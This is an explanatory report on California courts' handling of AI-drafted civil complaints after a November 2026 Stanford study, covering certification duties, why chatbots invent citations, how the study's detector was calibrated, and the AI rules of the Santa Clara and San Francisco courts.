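# California courts and AI-drafted filings after the November 2026 Stanford study

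## How does a civil complaint enter a California court, and who vouches for it?

A civil lawsuit in California begins with a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff states what happened, which legal claims follow from it and what the court should order. The plaintiff files it in a superior court, the trial court in each of the state's 58 counties. Many plaintiffs hire a lawyer to write the complaint. Others write it themselves as self-represented litigants, people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, both lawyers and self-represented litigants have been able to use generative AI, software that produces new text in response to a request, to draft some or all of a complaint.

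On 19 November 2026, Stanford University researchers published an estimate of how often AI is used to draft civil complaints. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints the researchers examined from Santa Clara County, and in almost none from 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives the same fraction for Santa Clara and San Francisco counties combined, excluding debt collection cases. These signs are features of a text that a calibrated detection program associates with AI writing, and they do not prove that software wrote any given complaint. How much the estimate matters depends partly on who reads a complaint after it is written and who is responsible for its contents.

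### What the clerk checks

A San Jose tenant who sues her landlord over a broken heater may file the complaint on paper if she has no lawyer. The California Rules of Court's *Trial Court Rules* let superior courts require electronic filing but exempt people who represent themselves. The *Civil Rules* of Santa Clara County Superior Court, which serves San Jose, contain the same exemption. Most of those local rules have been in force since 1 January 2026.

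A court clerk handles the complaint first and checks its form. The pages must measure 8½ by 11 inches, with numbered lines and type of at least 12 points, and the first page must show the parties, the court and the type of action in fixed positions. Each cause of action, or separate legal claim, needs its own number and a label such as "for fraud". The California Rules of Court forbid a clerk to accept a paper that breaks these requirements, but the clerk may not reject a paper for being handwritten or lacking an e-mail address. None of the format rules concerns how the text was written, so a complaint that a chatbot wrote passes this check if its format is correct.

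A clerk also may not reject a filing because its legal content looks wrong. Edward Voit, a prisoner without money who was defending a civil suit, asked the superior court in Santa Clara County to appoint him a lawyer. The clerk's office returned his motion several times, at first over the fee and finally with a demand that he cite precedent, though precedent for such appointments existed. In *Voit v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Court of Appeal ordered the superior court to file the motion and rule on it. The appeals court wrote that judges decide legal merit and that no statute, rule or case authorizes a clerk to demand precedent first. By the same reasoning, a clerk who notices that a complaint cites a nonexistent case, or suspects a chatbot wrote it, must file it anyway and leave the problem to a judge.

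How strictly clerks may enforce rules about form is less settled. Rule 2.118 of the state rules forbids them to file defective papers, but the *Voit* court wrote that a clerk should file even a defective document and tell the party to correct it. The California Court of Appeal had already held in *Rojas v. Cutsforth* (1998) that a clerk must accept a complaint that meets the local rules in substance. The clerk in that case had rejected the complaint because of a missing signature and a summons without the correct branch address. In *Carlson v. Department of Fish & Game* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a clerk must file a complaint that meets the state requirements, whatever a county's own rules add.

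Practice looks stricter than the case law. *Death by rejection*, an article in the legal trade paper Daily Journal, describes rejections over a missing electronic bookmark or a typo in a lawyer's address. Tehama County Superior Court returns an e-filed complaint when the case category the filer chose does not match the document, explaining that its clerks have no authority to decide which is correct. The judge in *Munoz v. Eyman* (2026), a Santa Barbara County Superior Court case, explained that a clerk who rejects an electronic filing must at least send a prompt notice with reasons. Under the same ruling, the day a clerk receives an e-filed complaint is only its potential filing date, which can matter to a plaintiff whose deadline to sue is about to expire.

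### From assignment to a first ruling

Once the clerk accepts the tenant's complaint, it goes to a case management judge under Santa Clara's rules. The clerk fills in the Civil Lawsuit Notice with the judge's name and the date of the first conference, which is roughly 180 days after filing. The tenant must then serve the complaint and the notice on her landlord.

No step so far requires a judge to read the complaint's allegations. The defendant or the defendant's lawyer is ordinarily the first reader with a motive to test them line by line. If the defendant never responds, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and the case then proceeds without that check.

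A defendant who thinks the complaint is legally hopeless can file a demurrer, an argument that the plaintiff would lose even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge who rules on it therefore generally takes the alleged facts as given. A judge who agrees "sustains" the demurrer, with or without leave to amend (permission to try again).

In the dispute behind the California Supreme Court's *Musaelian v. Adams* (2009), Mary Musaelian sued a creditor and his lawyer over their attempt to force the sale of her home to satisfy a judgment against her husband's business. The defendants demurred, arguing that a legal privilege for conduct in litigation defeated the first five of her six causes of action, and that the sixth, malicious prosecution, failed because the earlier state case had ended in the creditor's favor. Neither argument depended on whether her account of events was accurate.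 The trial judge in Sonoma County sustained the demurrers without leave to amend.

In Santa Clara, the case management judge hears pretrial motions, and the court usually posts a tentative ruling on the court day before the hearing, generally by 2 p.m. and no later than 3 p.m. A party who wants to contest the ruling must notify the court and the other side by 4 p.m. Otherwise, it becomes the order unless the judge has directed oral argument. A self-represented plaintiff may therefore have only an hour to learn that the case is in trouble and object.

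### Who makes the rules

Rules about filings come from the Legislature, the Judicial Council, the individual superior courts and individual judges, and they rank in that order.

The state constitution establishes the Judicial Council and requires it to adopt rules for court administration, practice and procedure that are not inconsistent with statute. Rules within that limit have the force of law, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Carlson*. Statutes rank above the council's rules, and the Legislature can use them to direct the council's work. For example, SB 574, the statute on lawyers' use of generative AI that the governor signed on 30 September 2026, directs the council to revisit its own standard on generative AI in judicial work, according to the text reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy in *SB 574* (2026).

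A local rule applies to cases filed in the superior court that adopted it. A standing order contains one judge's general instructions for all cases before that judge. State law overrides both. The foreword to Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Local Rules of Court* (2025) provides that the California Rules of Court apply if there is a conflict. Trial judges have inherent power to control the litigation before them, but under settled law, restated in the California Court of Appeal's *Lokeijak v. City of Irvine* (1998), they may not adopt a courtroom rule that conflicts with a statute or a Judicial Council rule.

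Appellate courts have struck down local rules and judges' orders that conflict with statute. In *Kalivas v. Barry Controls Corp.* (1996), the California Court of Appeal held that a judge violated the summary judgment statute by ordering the parties to file a joint statement of disputed and undisputed facts and taking the matter off the calendar until they did. In *Elkins v. Superior Court* (2007), a case involving a self-represented husband, the California Supreme Court held that a Contra Costa County rule and a matching trial order conflicted with statute because they required the parties to a divorce trial to present their case mostly through written declarations.

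Counties have even less room to experiment with complaints. Rule 3.20 of the California Rules of Court, *Preemption of local rules*, reserves pleadings, demurrers, motions and the format of papers for the Judicial Council. A local rule on any of these subjects is void unless a statute or state rule permits or requires it. A county that wanted every complaint to carry a notice about AI would probably need a statute or state rule that allows it.

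Local rules are also slow to change. They normally take effect only on 1 January or 1 July, and the *Trial Court Administration* provisions of the California Rules of Court require a court to file them with the Judicial Council 45 days ahead. The deadline for 1 January 2027 was therefore 17 November 2026, two days before the Stanford study came out. A local rule responding to the study would ordinarily take effect no earlier than July 2027, although the state rules allow other dates. Standing orders may be no quicker, because the California Court of Appeal's *Hall v. Superior Court* treats individual judges' rules as local rules, subject to the same publication, comment and filing requirements. A judge who simply posts a new AI instruction on a web page could face a challenge on that basis.

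### What a signature certifies

No one at the court vouches for a complaint. The person who signs it does. Under the California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 128.7* (2023), at least one attorney must sign every pleading in his or her own name, and a party without an attorney must sign personally. By presenting the paper to the court, the attorney or unrepresented party certifies the following, "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief" and after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances:

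1. The signer is not presenting the paper primarily for an improper purpose, such as harassment, needless delay or driving up the cost of the case.
2. Existing law supports the legal contentions, or else a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law or making new law does.
3. The factual allegations have evidentiary support or, if the paper specifically identifies them as such, are likely to have it after further investigation or discovery (the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other).
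4. Any denials of fact have a basis in the evidence or, again if the paper identifies them as such, in a reasonable lack of information.

The same requirement applies to a partner in a law firm and the tenant with the broken heater. A judge could perhaps expect more legal research from the partner, since the test is what was reasonable in the circumstances, but the tenant must still make the inquiry.

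The certification is not a guarantee, so someone who checked sensibly and turned out to be wrong has not violated the section. A pleading also generally needs no sworn statement. But the duty comes from presenting the paper, no matter who or what wrote it. A plaintiff who signs a chatbot's draft has certified every allegation in it, including those she skimmed.

A court may not impose a monetary sanction on a represented party for unsupported legal contentions, the second item above, but it may impose one on a self-represented party, who is responsible for the law as well as the facts. SB 574, which will take effect on 1 January 2027 under the usual timetable for California statutes, bans citations that the responsible attorney has not personally verified. It also renumbers the list without updating the cross-reference in the exemption for represented parties, so the exemption will refer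 to the new citation paragraph instead of the one on legal contentions. It is unclear whether judges will apply the exemption literally.

The California Supreme Court explained in *Musaelian* that the Legislature modeled section 128.7 almost word for word on federal Rule 11, and that the section's main purpose is to deter abusive filings. The trial judge in that case found that no reasonable person could have believed the suit had merit, and ordered Musaelian and her lawyer to pay $25,050. The higher courts rejected the award only because the lawyer who was to receive it had represented himself and so had incurred no attorney's fees.

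### Why generative AI produces false citations, and why a complaint is different from a brief

A language model writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, what text would plausibly come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text that includes many court opinions. Case citations are easy to imitate because they have a regular format: two names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page and a year. The model can produce a citation in that format whether or not the case exists, because prediction alone does not include looking the case up. Citations to famous cases tend to be right because those cases recur so often in the training text. The model has less to draw on for obscure points, which are often where litigants most want support. Products that connect a model to a legal database reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because the model can still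 misquote a real case or cite it for a proposition the case does not support.

An invented citation reads as smoothly as a real one. The State Bar, which licenses California's lawyers, has warned that generative AI answers in a manner that "projects confidence", in guidance quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026) analysis. The same analysis describes a lawyer who filed an opening brief on appeal in which nearly all of the quotations were fake. He told the court he had not known that generative AI frequently invents legal sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, counted more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, from both lawyers and self-represented litigants.

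That lawyer's document was a brief, a written argument about why the law favors one side. Briefs depend on citations, which anyone with access to a law library can check. California's pleading statute requires a complaint to state the facts behind each claim, in ordinary and concise language, and to demand relief. Many complaints cite a few statutes and hardly any cases, so there may be no citation to get wrong.

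An AI-drafted complaint can misstate the facts. Suppose the tenant tells a chatbot that her heater broke in December and her landlord ignored her. The draft alleges that she "provided repeated written notice", because complaints of this kind usually contain such an allegation. In fact, she telephoned twice. No database would reveal the error. It is not the clerk's role to ask about it, and a judge ruling on a demurrer would take the allegation as true. The landlord knows it is false but may need months of discovery to show it. Until then, the only safeguard is the tenant's own reading of the draft before she signs.

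A draft can also add causes of action that do not fit the facts. Ordinary court procedure handles those better, because a defendant can seek to remove them by demurrer, though that requires a motion and a hearing. Counts of fabricated citations will miss both kinds of error in any complaint that cites no cases. The Stanford researchers, who examined complaints, had to look for AI drafting in the prose itself.

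## What did the Stanford study measure and find?

The Stanford study, *Detection Objection*, is by researchers at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). They collected complaints from four state trial courts, including the superior courts in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, and estimated what share showed signs of AI drafting. According to KQED, the researchers describe it as the first attempt to measure this in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases.

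A complaint doesn't normally say whether a chatbot helped write it, and AI detectors turned out to be unreliable on legal text. Much of the researchers' work therefore went into finding a reliable way to estimate the overall share of AI-assisted complaints despite the detector's errors.

### Why one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98%

An AI detector scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text. To count AI-written texts, a researcher has to choose settings, such as the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Stanford HAI reports that one detector flagged as few as 10% or as many as 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on the settings. The detector's output alone is not enough to choose between those figures.

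An invented example shows how the cutoff could produce a range that wide. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Most human-written newspaper articles might score below 0.1 and most AI-written ones above 0.9, so moving the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 would change almost nothing. But if nearly every complaint scored between 0.4 and 0.6, whoever wrote it, a cutoff of 0.4 would flag nearly all of them and a cutoff of 0.6 would flag hardly any.

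Complaints might cluster like this because they share so much wording. Stanford HAI points out that law has a narrower vocabulary than general speech and repeats a lot of boilerplate, or stock wording, which gives a detector less evidence to use. The tenant with the broken heater might write that she "is informed and believes, and on that basis alleges" that her landlord knew about the problem. Lawyers used that phrase for decades before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots learned it from their writing, so the phrase is no evidence of who drafted her complaint. The makers of commercial detectors may also have trained them on little or no legal writing, so good results on essays or news articles may not carry over to court papers.

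Detectors also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to legal language. Responding to an earlier study that relied on such tools, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* called them "a limited signal, not a verdict" and warned that they can both flag human writing and miss AI writing. Earlier research had found that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers, who may be common among self-represented litigants. In another experiment, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. The response was especially wary of the earlier study's recommendation to repeat the exercise on state court data.

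### PhantomDocket, a set of filings with known AI use

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need texts whose origin they already know. Human-written examples are easy to find, because court records hold complaints filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Reliable examples of AI drafting are much harder to find. Researchers could ask a chatbot to write complaints, but the results would depend on their prompts and might not resemble what real litigants file.

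The Stanford team used filings in which judges had found fictitious citations. A filing that cites several nonexistent cases almost certainly had help from generative AI, though a person can misremember a case name. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of cases with such filings since April 2025. By April 2026 it held more than 1,200 cases, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The Stanford researchers combined material from the database with a set of control filings and called the benchmark PhantomDocket. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) puts the number of filings with fake citations at nearly 1,000.

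The choice of controls affects what a benchmark like this measures. If most of the filings with fabricated citations came from self-represented litigants and most of the controls came from law firms, a detector could score well by recognizing amateur writing. Good controls would match the AI filings in document type and filer type, leaving AI use as the main difference.

Stanford HAI reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, and EditLens, a tool for estimating how heavily AI has edited a text, either failed to detect the AI use in these filings automatically or needed extensive tuning. This is discouraging because these filings should be among the easier cases. Someone who files a citation without checking that the case exists probably hasn't rewritten much of the chatbot's prose either.

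The benchmark also has weaknesses. A fabricated citation shows that AI supplied the citation, but the litigant may have written the surrounding paragraphs. Complaints cite few cases, so many of the benchmark filings were presumably briefs and motions. Using those filings to study complaints assumes that AI leaves similar traces in both kinds of document.

### ScoreMix, and how to correct a detector's count

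The second part of the method, ScoreMix, adjusts the detector's output. Stanford HAI describes it as a way to calibrate detectors and report how many filings resemble those with fabricated citations more than they resemble those from before ChatGPT.

The simplest correction of this general kind, which is not ScoreMix itself, needs only a line of algebra. Let π be the true share of complaints that AI helped to draft. Let s be the share of AI-drafted filings that the detector flags, and f the share of other filings that it flags by mistake. The share of all complaints that it flags, p, is then

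p = sπ + f(1 − π), which rearranges to π = (p − f) / (s − f).

A benchmark of known AI filings is used to measure s, the share of AI-drafted filings the detector flags, and filings from before ChatGPT are used to measure f, the share of human-written filings it flags by mistake. The invented numbers below show how two settings of one detector could flag 10% and 98% of the same complaints and still produce the same estimate of the share drafted with AI.

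| Setting | AI-drafted filings flagged (s) | Other filings flagged (f) | All complaints flagged (p) | Corrected share (π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25% | 1% | about 10% | 36% |
| Lenient | 100% | 97% | about 98% | 36% |

The strict setting misses most of the AI drafting, while the lenient one flags almost everything. The correction accounts for both problems, but it works best when a setting clearly separates AI-drafted filings from the rest, so it is much more sensitive to errors in f at the lenient setting. If the researchers had measured f there as 96% when it was really 97%, their corrected share would rise from 36% to 52%. If they had measured f at the strict setting as 2% when it was really 1%, the estimate would fall only to about 33%.

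The name ScoreMix suggests a more refined version of the same idea, a mixture model, which uses the whole range of scores instead of a single cutoff. It treats the scores of the 2026 complaints as a blend of two known patterns, one from AI-assisted filings and one from filings written before ChatGPT, and finds the proportions that best reproduce those scores. Researchers have used similar methods outside the law. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a 2024 study that estimated the AI share of peer reviews at AI conferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the share that made the observed text most probable. The estimate was 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text just after ChatGPT's release.

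Methods like those in the Stanford study can give a good estimate of how many of a thousand complaints AI drafted, but they don't settle whether AI drafted the one suspicious complaint before a judge. Similarly, an insurer can predict how many of its customers will crash next year without being able to name them.

Stanford HAI calls the resulting estimates conservative, which is plausible given the choice of reference filings. If a lawyer asks Claude for a first draft and then rewrites most of it, her complaint may be closer to the writing of 2021 than to a filing full of invented cases, and the method would then not count it. The estimates are therefore likely to miss careful users of AI, who may be more common among lawyers than among self-represented litigants.

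The method could also overcount. It measures resemblance, so any other change since 2022 that made complaints read more like chatbot prose would look like AI drafting. For example, lawyers who read AI text all day may pick up some of its habits. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise from almost nothing to a third in four years, but it could account for part of it.

### The results for each county and type of filer

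In Santa Clara County, the measured share of complaints with AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third. The low 2022 figure is reassuring because almost no AI drafting was possible then, so a working method should find very little. It is weaker evidence if the researchers also used Santa Clara's 2022 complaints to calibrate the method, since the calibration itself would partly produce the low figure.

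The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. Signs of AI drafting appeared in 19% of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in Santa Clara in 2024 and in 72% in 2026, according to Focal News. About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed there in 2026 also showed signs of it. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports AI-generated text in one in five complaints in a study of federal courts. That study did not use Stanford's calibration, so its rate may differ from Stanford's partly because of method.

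False positives matter most for the self-represented figure, given the concern about non-native English speakers. The near-zero result for 2022 does little to rule them out. If self-represented plaintiffs file only a small fraction of all complaints, the method could wrongly count many of theirs and the overall share would still be tiny. The 2024 figure is a better check. Only 19% of self-represented complaints showed signs of AI use that year, so the method can hardly have wrongly counted more than about 19% of them, and some of those surely did involve AI. Unless the way these plaintiffs write without AI changed a great deal in two years, false positives can explain only a minor part of the 72%.

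San Francisco's rate is less clear. KQED's figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco could mean more than a third of complaints in each county or more than a third of the two counties' complaints combined. If it is a combined figure, San Francisco's rate could be below a third. For example, if both counties had the same number of complaints, rates of 40% in Santa Clara and 30% in San Francisco would average 35%.

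Leaving out debt collection also affects what the figure means. These cases were likely excluded because debt collectors file large numbers of nearly identical complaints from templates. Running a detector on them would reveal little about who wrote them, and they could dominate the sample. But they are still civil lawsuits that the courts have to process. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 civil complaints concerned debt collection and none of those showed signs of AI drafting. If 36% of the other 600 did, that would be 216 complaints, or about 22% of the total. The researchers did not claim to have found AI in a third of all civil lawsuits.

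### Lawyers probably filed most of the complaints with signs of AI drafting

The study's rates suggest that most AI-drafted complaints in Santa Clara come from people with lawyers, although the jump to 72% can give the opposite impression. Each group's total depends on how many complaints it files as well as how often it uses AI.

Take an illustrative 1,000 complaints, of which 36% show signs of AI drafting. Assume a rate of 72% for self-represented plaintiffs and 33% for lawyers. If x is the self-represented share of all complaints, then

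0.72x + 0.33(1 − x) = 0.36, so x = 0.03 / 0.39, or about 7.7%.

Self-represented plaintiffs would then have filed about 77 of the 1,000 complaints, and about 55 of those would show signs of AI drafting. Lawyers would have filed the other 923, and about 305 of those would show signs. So lawyers would have filed roughly 85% of the 360 complaints with signs of AI drafting.

The split depends on rounding, since "more than a third" and "about a third" are loose figures. If the lawyers' rate were 30%, self-represented plaintiffs would file about 143 of the 1,000 complaints, and lawyers' share of the 360 with signs of AI use would fall to about 71%. If the overall rate were 40% and the lawyers' rate stayed at 33%, their share would be about 68%. Self-represented plaintiffs would account for most of the complaints with signs of AI use only if the overall rate were above about 45%, which would be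 odd to describe as "more than a third".

A court that checked only self-represented litigants for AI use would therefore probably miss most of it. But a self-represented plaintiff in Santa Clara is now more likely than not to file a complaint with signs of AI drafting, and she has no colleague or supervising partner to read it before she signs.

### Quality, outcomes and the number of lawsuits

The study measured how complaints were written, and it did not grade them. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who was not involved in the research, told reporters that AI use by itself implies nothing about a document's quality. She knows the PhantomDocket material from another angle, having earlier used Charlotin's database to look at which lawyers were getting caught, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

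Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, said in comments reported by Focal News that many self-represented litigants use generative AI in place of an internet search or a trip to the library. He said it could help them write better complaints than they would with little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about harm that a search for fake cases would miss, because a chatbot may cite only real cases and "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon". Ho thinks it is too late to keep lawyers and the public from using AI, though some judges might prefer that.

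The researchers used filings with fabricated citations as samples of AI prose. They found that more than a third of complaints show signs of AI drafting. This does not mean that a third contain invented cases, since a Santa Clara complaint may resemble the samples in style without containing any citations.

The study also does not show whether AI helps people win. Pfefferkorn suggested that future research examine this, and said that if AI helps litigants draft documents but not win, they will need to adjust their expectations of it. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines whether outcomes in federal courts changed after generative AI arrived. Even if AI-drafted complaints failed more often, that would not prove that AI made them worse, because people with weaker cases may be more likely to turn to a chatbot when no lawyer will represent them.

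The rates also don't show how many extra lawsuits AI has led to, if any. Suppose self-represented plaintiffs filed 100 complaints in some court in 2024, and 19 showed signs of AI drafting. If they filed 100 again in 2026 and 72 showed signs, then 53 more plaintiffs used AI, but the court received no more complaints than before. The percentages would be the same if the number of complaints without signs had stayed at 81 while AI drew in people who would otherwise never have sued. Those 81 would then be 28% of about 289 complaints, nearly three times as many as the court received in 2024. Researchers need counts of filings to tell these possibilities apart, and *Pro Se Automation* has compiled them for the federal courts.

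The study may be harder to repeat in a few years. The researchers expect AI writing to become more difficult to detect as developers train language models to imitate human text and style, according to KQED. PhantomDocket would need regular updates, because filings from 2025 may be a poor guide to how chatbots write in 2028. Newer models may also invent fewer citations, leaving researchers with fewer filings they can be confident AI helped write. If the measured share of AI-drafted complaints then fell, researchers would have difficulty telling whether people were using AI less or the detectors were missing more of it.

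## How have the Santa Clara and San Francisco courts responded?

Neither superior court appears to have responded publicly to the Stanford study as of 5 December 2026, and news searches found no statement from their judges or executives. It is less clear whether the Judicial Council or its chair, Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, has commented. The courts' silence may not mean much, because only 16 days had passed since the study came out, including the Thanksgiving holiday.

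Santa Clara's court already had a rule on AI, which took effect on 1 July 2026, more than four months before the study, so it can't be a reaction to it. San Francisco's local rules list no rule on AI.

### What Santa Clara's rule requires

Rule 10 of Santa Clara County Superior Court's General Court and Administration Rules applies to criminal, family and probate cases as well as civil ones. Anyone who files a document, image or recording "is certifying the accuracy of the material and any statements made therein", whether or not AI helped to produce it. People who use generative AI must also review the material for errors, omissions and "hallucinated" (made-up) output. If such output has already reached the court, they must take reasonable steps to correct it. Whoever "authorizes or uses" the output is responsible for it, which could include a law firm partner who lets a junior lawyer draft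 with Claude.

Under Rule 10, a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot has to check that the cases in it exist. The rule does not mention citations specifically, but a fabricated case is plainly hallucinated output. The lawyer does not have to attach copies of the cases or sign a separate statement that she checked them.

For the tenant with the broken heater, most of this repeats what her signature already certifies under section 128.7. The wording on accuracy is arguably stricter because it omits the statute's reference to a reasonable inquiry. A judge would probably not hold the difference against her, since the statute takes precedence.

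The main addition requires anyone who submits ex parte material containing AI-produced text, recordings or images to "disclose this fact in the filing or submission". A judge may consider ex parte material without the usual notice to the other side or a full hearing. The rule's examples include search warrant affidavits, requests for restraining orders and applications for temporary relief.

A tenant who has ChatGPT write her complaint does not have to disclose that, because an ordinary complaint is not ex parte material. If she then uses ChatGPT to write an application for an emergency order to restore her heat, she must disclose it. The Stanford researchers therefore had no disclosures from complaints to compare with their detector's results.

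Treating the two kinds of filing differently makes some sense, because hardly anyone has time to check an ex parte application. Under the civil rules of Santa Clara County Superior Court, most applicants need only notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before they file. Any written opposition is due by the end of the filing day, and the judge tries to rule within 24 to 48 hours. A search warrant application usually has no opponent until after the search. By contrast, a landlord who receives a complaint normally has 30 days to respond.

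The disclosure duty covers more software than the duty to review does. It applies to "Machine Learning or Artificial Intelligence tools" in general, and the rule defines generative AI as only one kind of machine learning. Speech recognition and automatic translation typically use machine learning too, so a Vietnamese speaker who translates her request for a restraining order with a phone app would apparently have to disclose that she used AI. She does not have to name the app or explain what it did, so the judge may not know whether software translated her account or made up parts of it.

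Part of the disclosure duty may be open to challenge. Rule 3.20 of the state rules voids most local rules on pleadings, motions, ex parte applications and provisional remedies, such as temporary injunctions, in civil cases. It exempts criminal, family, probate and civil harassment cases, so the duty looks safe for search warrants and many restraining orders. But a litigant in an ordinary civil suit who failed to disclose AI use in an emergency application could argue that the county had no power to require disclosure.

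Rule 10 itself sets no penalty. The civil rules let a judge strike a pleading, dismiss a case or order payment of the other side's expenses when someone breaks "these rules". It is unclear whether that phrase covers the general rules, which include rule 10.

### San Francisco relies on state law

San Francisco Superior Court's *Uniform Local Rules of Court* (2026) took effect in their current form on the same day as Santa Clara's AI rule. Their headings and index list nothing on AI or citation checking. The chapter on court administration, which the court revised that day, would be a natural place for such a rule. It covers the format of papers, courtesy copies and electronic filing in detail, and requires parties to redact barcodes from paper filings, but it does not mention AI.

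The two counties differ little in practice on complaints, because a San Francisco plaintiff is still responsible for an AI-drafted complaint under section 128.7. They differ more on ex parte applications. A chatbot-written request for an emergency order would need a disclosure in Santa Clara County but not in San Francisco, unless the San Francisco judge's own instructions required one.

No civil judge in Santa Clara is known to have issued a standing order on AI, and the San Francisco court is not known to have issued a public notice on it, though either could exist. Individual San Francisco judges may also have their own standing orders, so the local rules alone don't establish what a particular courtroom requires.

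In September 2025 the state judiciary published a short guide that advises court users to "Make sure the court allows you to use AI" and to ensure that their papers are correct even if AI helped (California Courts, 2025). The first piece of advice could confuse San Franciscans without lawyers, because the local rules don't specify whether AI is allowed. Court users there can presumably use it, since the rules contain no ban.

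The San Francisco court's approach to private information is one model for a future AI rule. In electronically filed cases, lawyers and parties are solely responsible for redacting personal identifiers. The clerk does not check each paper for redactions, and the court may sanction those who fail to make them. A rule on fabricated citations could work the same way without giving clerks any new task.

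In both counties, a judge reads complaints before the clerk files them only when they come from vexatious litigants (roughly, people who repeatedly bring baseless suits) who are under an order to get permission before suing again. These litigants must submit the proposed complaint with a declaration explaining its merit. Santa Clara's current version of this rule took effect at the same time as its AI rule, but it applies regardless of how the plaintiff wrote the complaint.

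### How quickly could either court act?

A new local rule would be the slowest option. Because of the 45-day filing requirement, which also appears in Government Code section 68071, a rule filed on or after 19 November ordinarily could not take effect until 1 July 2027.

The state's *Trial Court Administration* rules also require courts to hold a comment period before they adopt a rule, and courts must send proposed civil rules to the county bar association, the nearest office of the state Attorney General and the county's lawyers. San Francisco Superior Court took comments on its January 2026 rules from 17 September to 1 November 2025, and on its July 2026 rules from 18 March to 2 May 2026.

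Other counties keep a similar calendar. San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Local Rules* (2026) page lists 1 January and 1 July as its annual update dates. Daily Journal's *OC court proposes local rule changes* (2026) reported in August that Orange County was already taking comments on rules for January. If San Francisco keeps to its pattern, the public would first see a proposed rule prompted by the study around mid-March 2027.

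Santa Clara probably had a draft of its AI rule by early April 2026. To have the rule in force on 1 July 2026, the court would ordinarily have filed it by 17 May, after about 45 days of comment. If either court's rules gain an AI provision on 1 January 2027, it will almost certainly not be a response to the study, because the court would normally have finished taking comments on it by early November.

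A presiding judge who needs to act quickly can ask the chair of the Judicial Council to approve a different effective date for good cause. Courts have also used less formal routes. San Mateo County Superior Court issued its *Court Policy on the Use of Generative AI* as a notice on 18 March 2025, according to Legal Professionals, Inc.'s *New Policy in San Mateo County Superior Court* (2025). The presiding judge of Orange County Superior Court's appellate division issued an administrative order, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

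| Route | Earliest start after 19 November 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Local rule on the ordinary timetable | 1 July 2027 | Generally cannot cover subjects that rule 3.20 reserves for the state |
| Local rule with a special date | Whatever date the Chief Justice approves | Same limit, and the court must show good cause |
| Judge's standing order | Within days, if the judge simply posts it | May be invalid if the judge skips the steps for a local rule |
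| Public notice | The same day | Can remind people of existing duties but probably cannot add new ones |
| Order in a single case | The same day | Applies only to that case |

The faster routes are legally weaker. A notice can tell plaintiffs that they are responsible for what a chatbot writes, because section 128.7 already makes them responsible. But if a notice required every complaint to disclose AI use, a plaintiff could object that the court had made a local rule without following the procedure for adopting one. Under *Hall v. Superior Court*, a plaintiff could raise the same objection to a standing order. Santa Clara's civil rules direct one judge to develop standing orders and post them online, but only for petitions for writs of mandate, which ask a court to order a public body to carry out a legal duty. The rules suggest that these orders cover topics such as briefing schedules and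 page limits.

A judge can deal with a suspicious document in a case before her without a general rule. If a brief cites a decision she cannot find, she can order the lawyer to produce it that day. This works less well for complaints, which often cite no cases.

Judges can also tell lawyers directly what they want. McManis Faulkner, a San Jose law firm, described a 2025 panel at which Santa Clara's civil judges asked lawyers to be brief and to make their request clear within the first four paragraphs. Judges could give advice about AI in the same way, though it would probably reach few self-represented plaintiffs.

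### Work that began before the study

The state judiciary has been working on AI since 2024. According to *The Judicial Council's task force on generative artificial intelligence*, an article in the trial lawyers' magazine *Advocate*, Guerrero made generative AI a major priority in her State of the Judiciary address that March. She soon assigned work on the subject to Mary Greenwood, who leads the appeals court that covers Santa Clara County, and Arturo Castro, an Alameda County judge.

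Castro later joined a statewide task force under Brad Hill, another appellate justice. According to an April 2025 summary by the Judicial Council of California (2025), the task force can develop its own proposals, oversee policy recommendations on AI in the courts and coordinate with other government bodies.

The early responses concerned the courts' own use of AI. In July 2025 the Judicial Council of California was considering rule 10.430, on generative AI in court-related work. By March 2026 most of the 58 superior courts had decided to allow such use, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026). Rule 10.430 does not govern what litigants file.

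The governor signed SB 574 seven weeks before the study came out, so the statute is not a response to it, although the statewide duties it adds for lawyers' filings will take effect on 1 January 2027, six weeks after the study. Any changes that the Judicial Council proposes in 2027 to its standard on judges' use of AI may not be responses either, since SB 574 requires a review of that standard.

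## Must lawyers tell the court that they used AI?

Yes, SB 574 requires California lawyers who use generative AI in their legal work to disclose it to the court from 1 January 2027. The statute, Chapter 858 of 2026, takes effect on that date because it has no urgency clause and sets no start date of its own. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*, an analysis published in August 2026, gave the same date.

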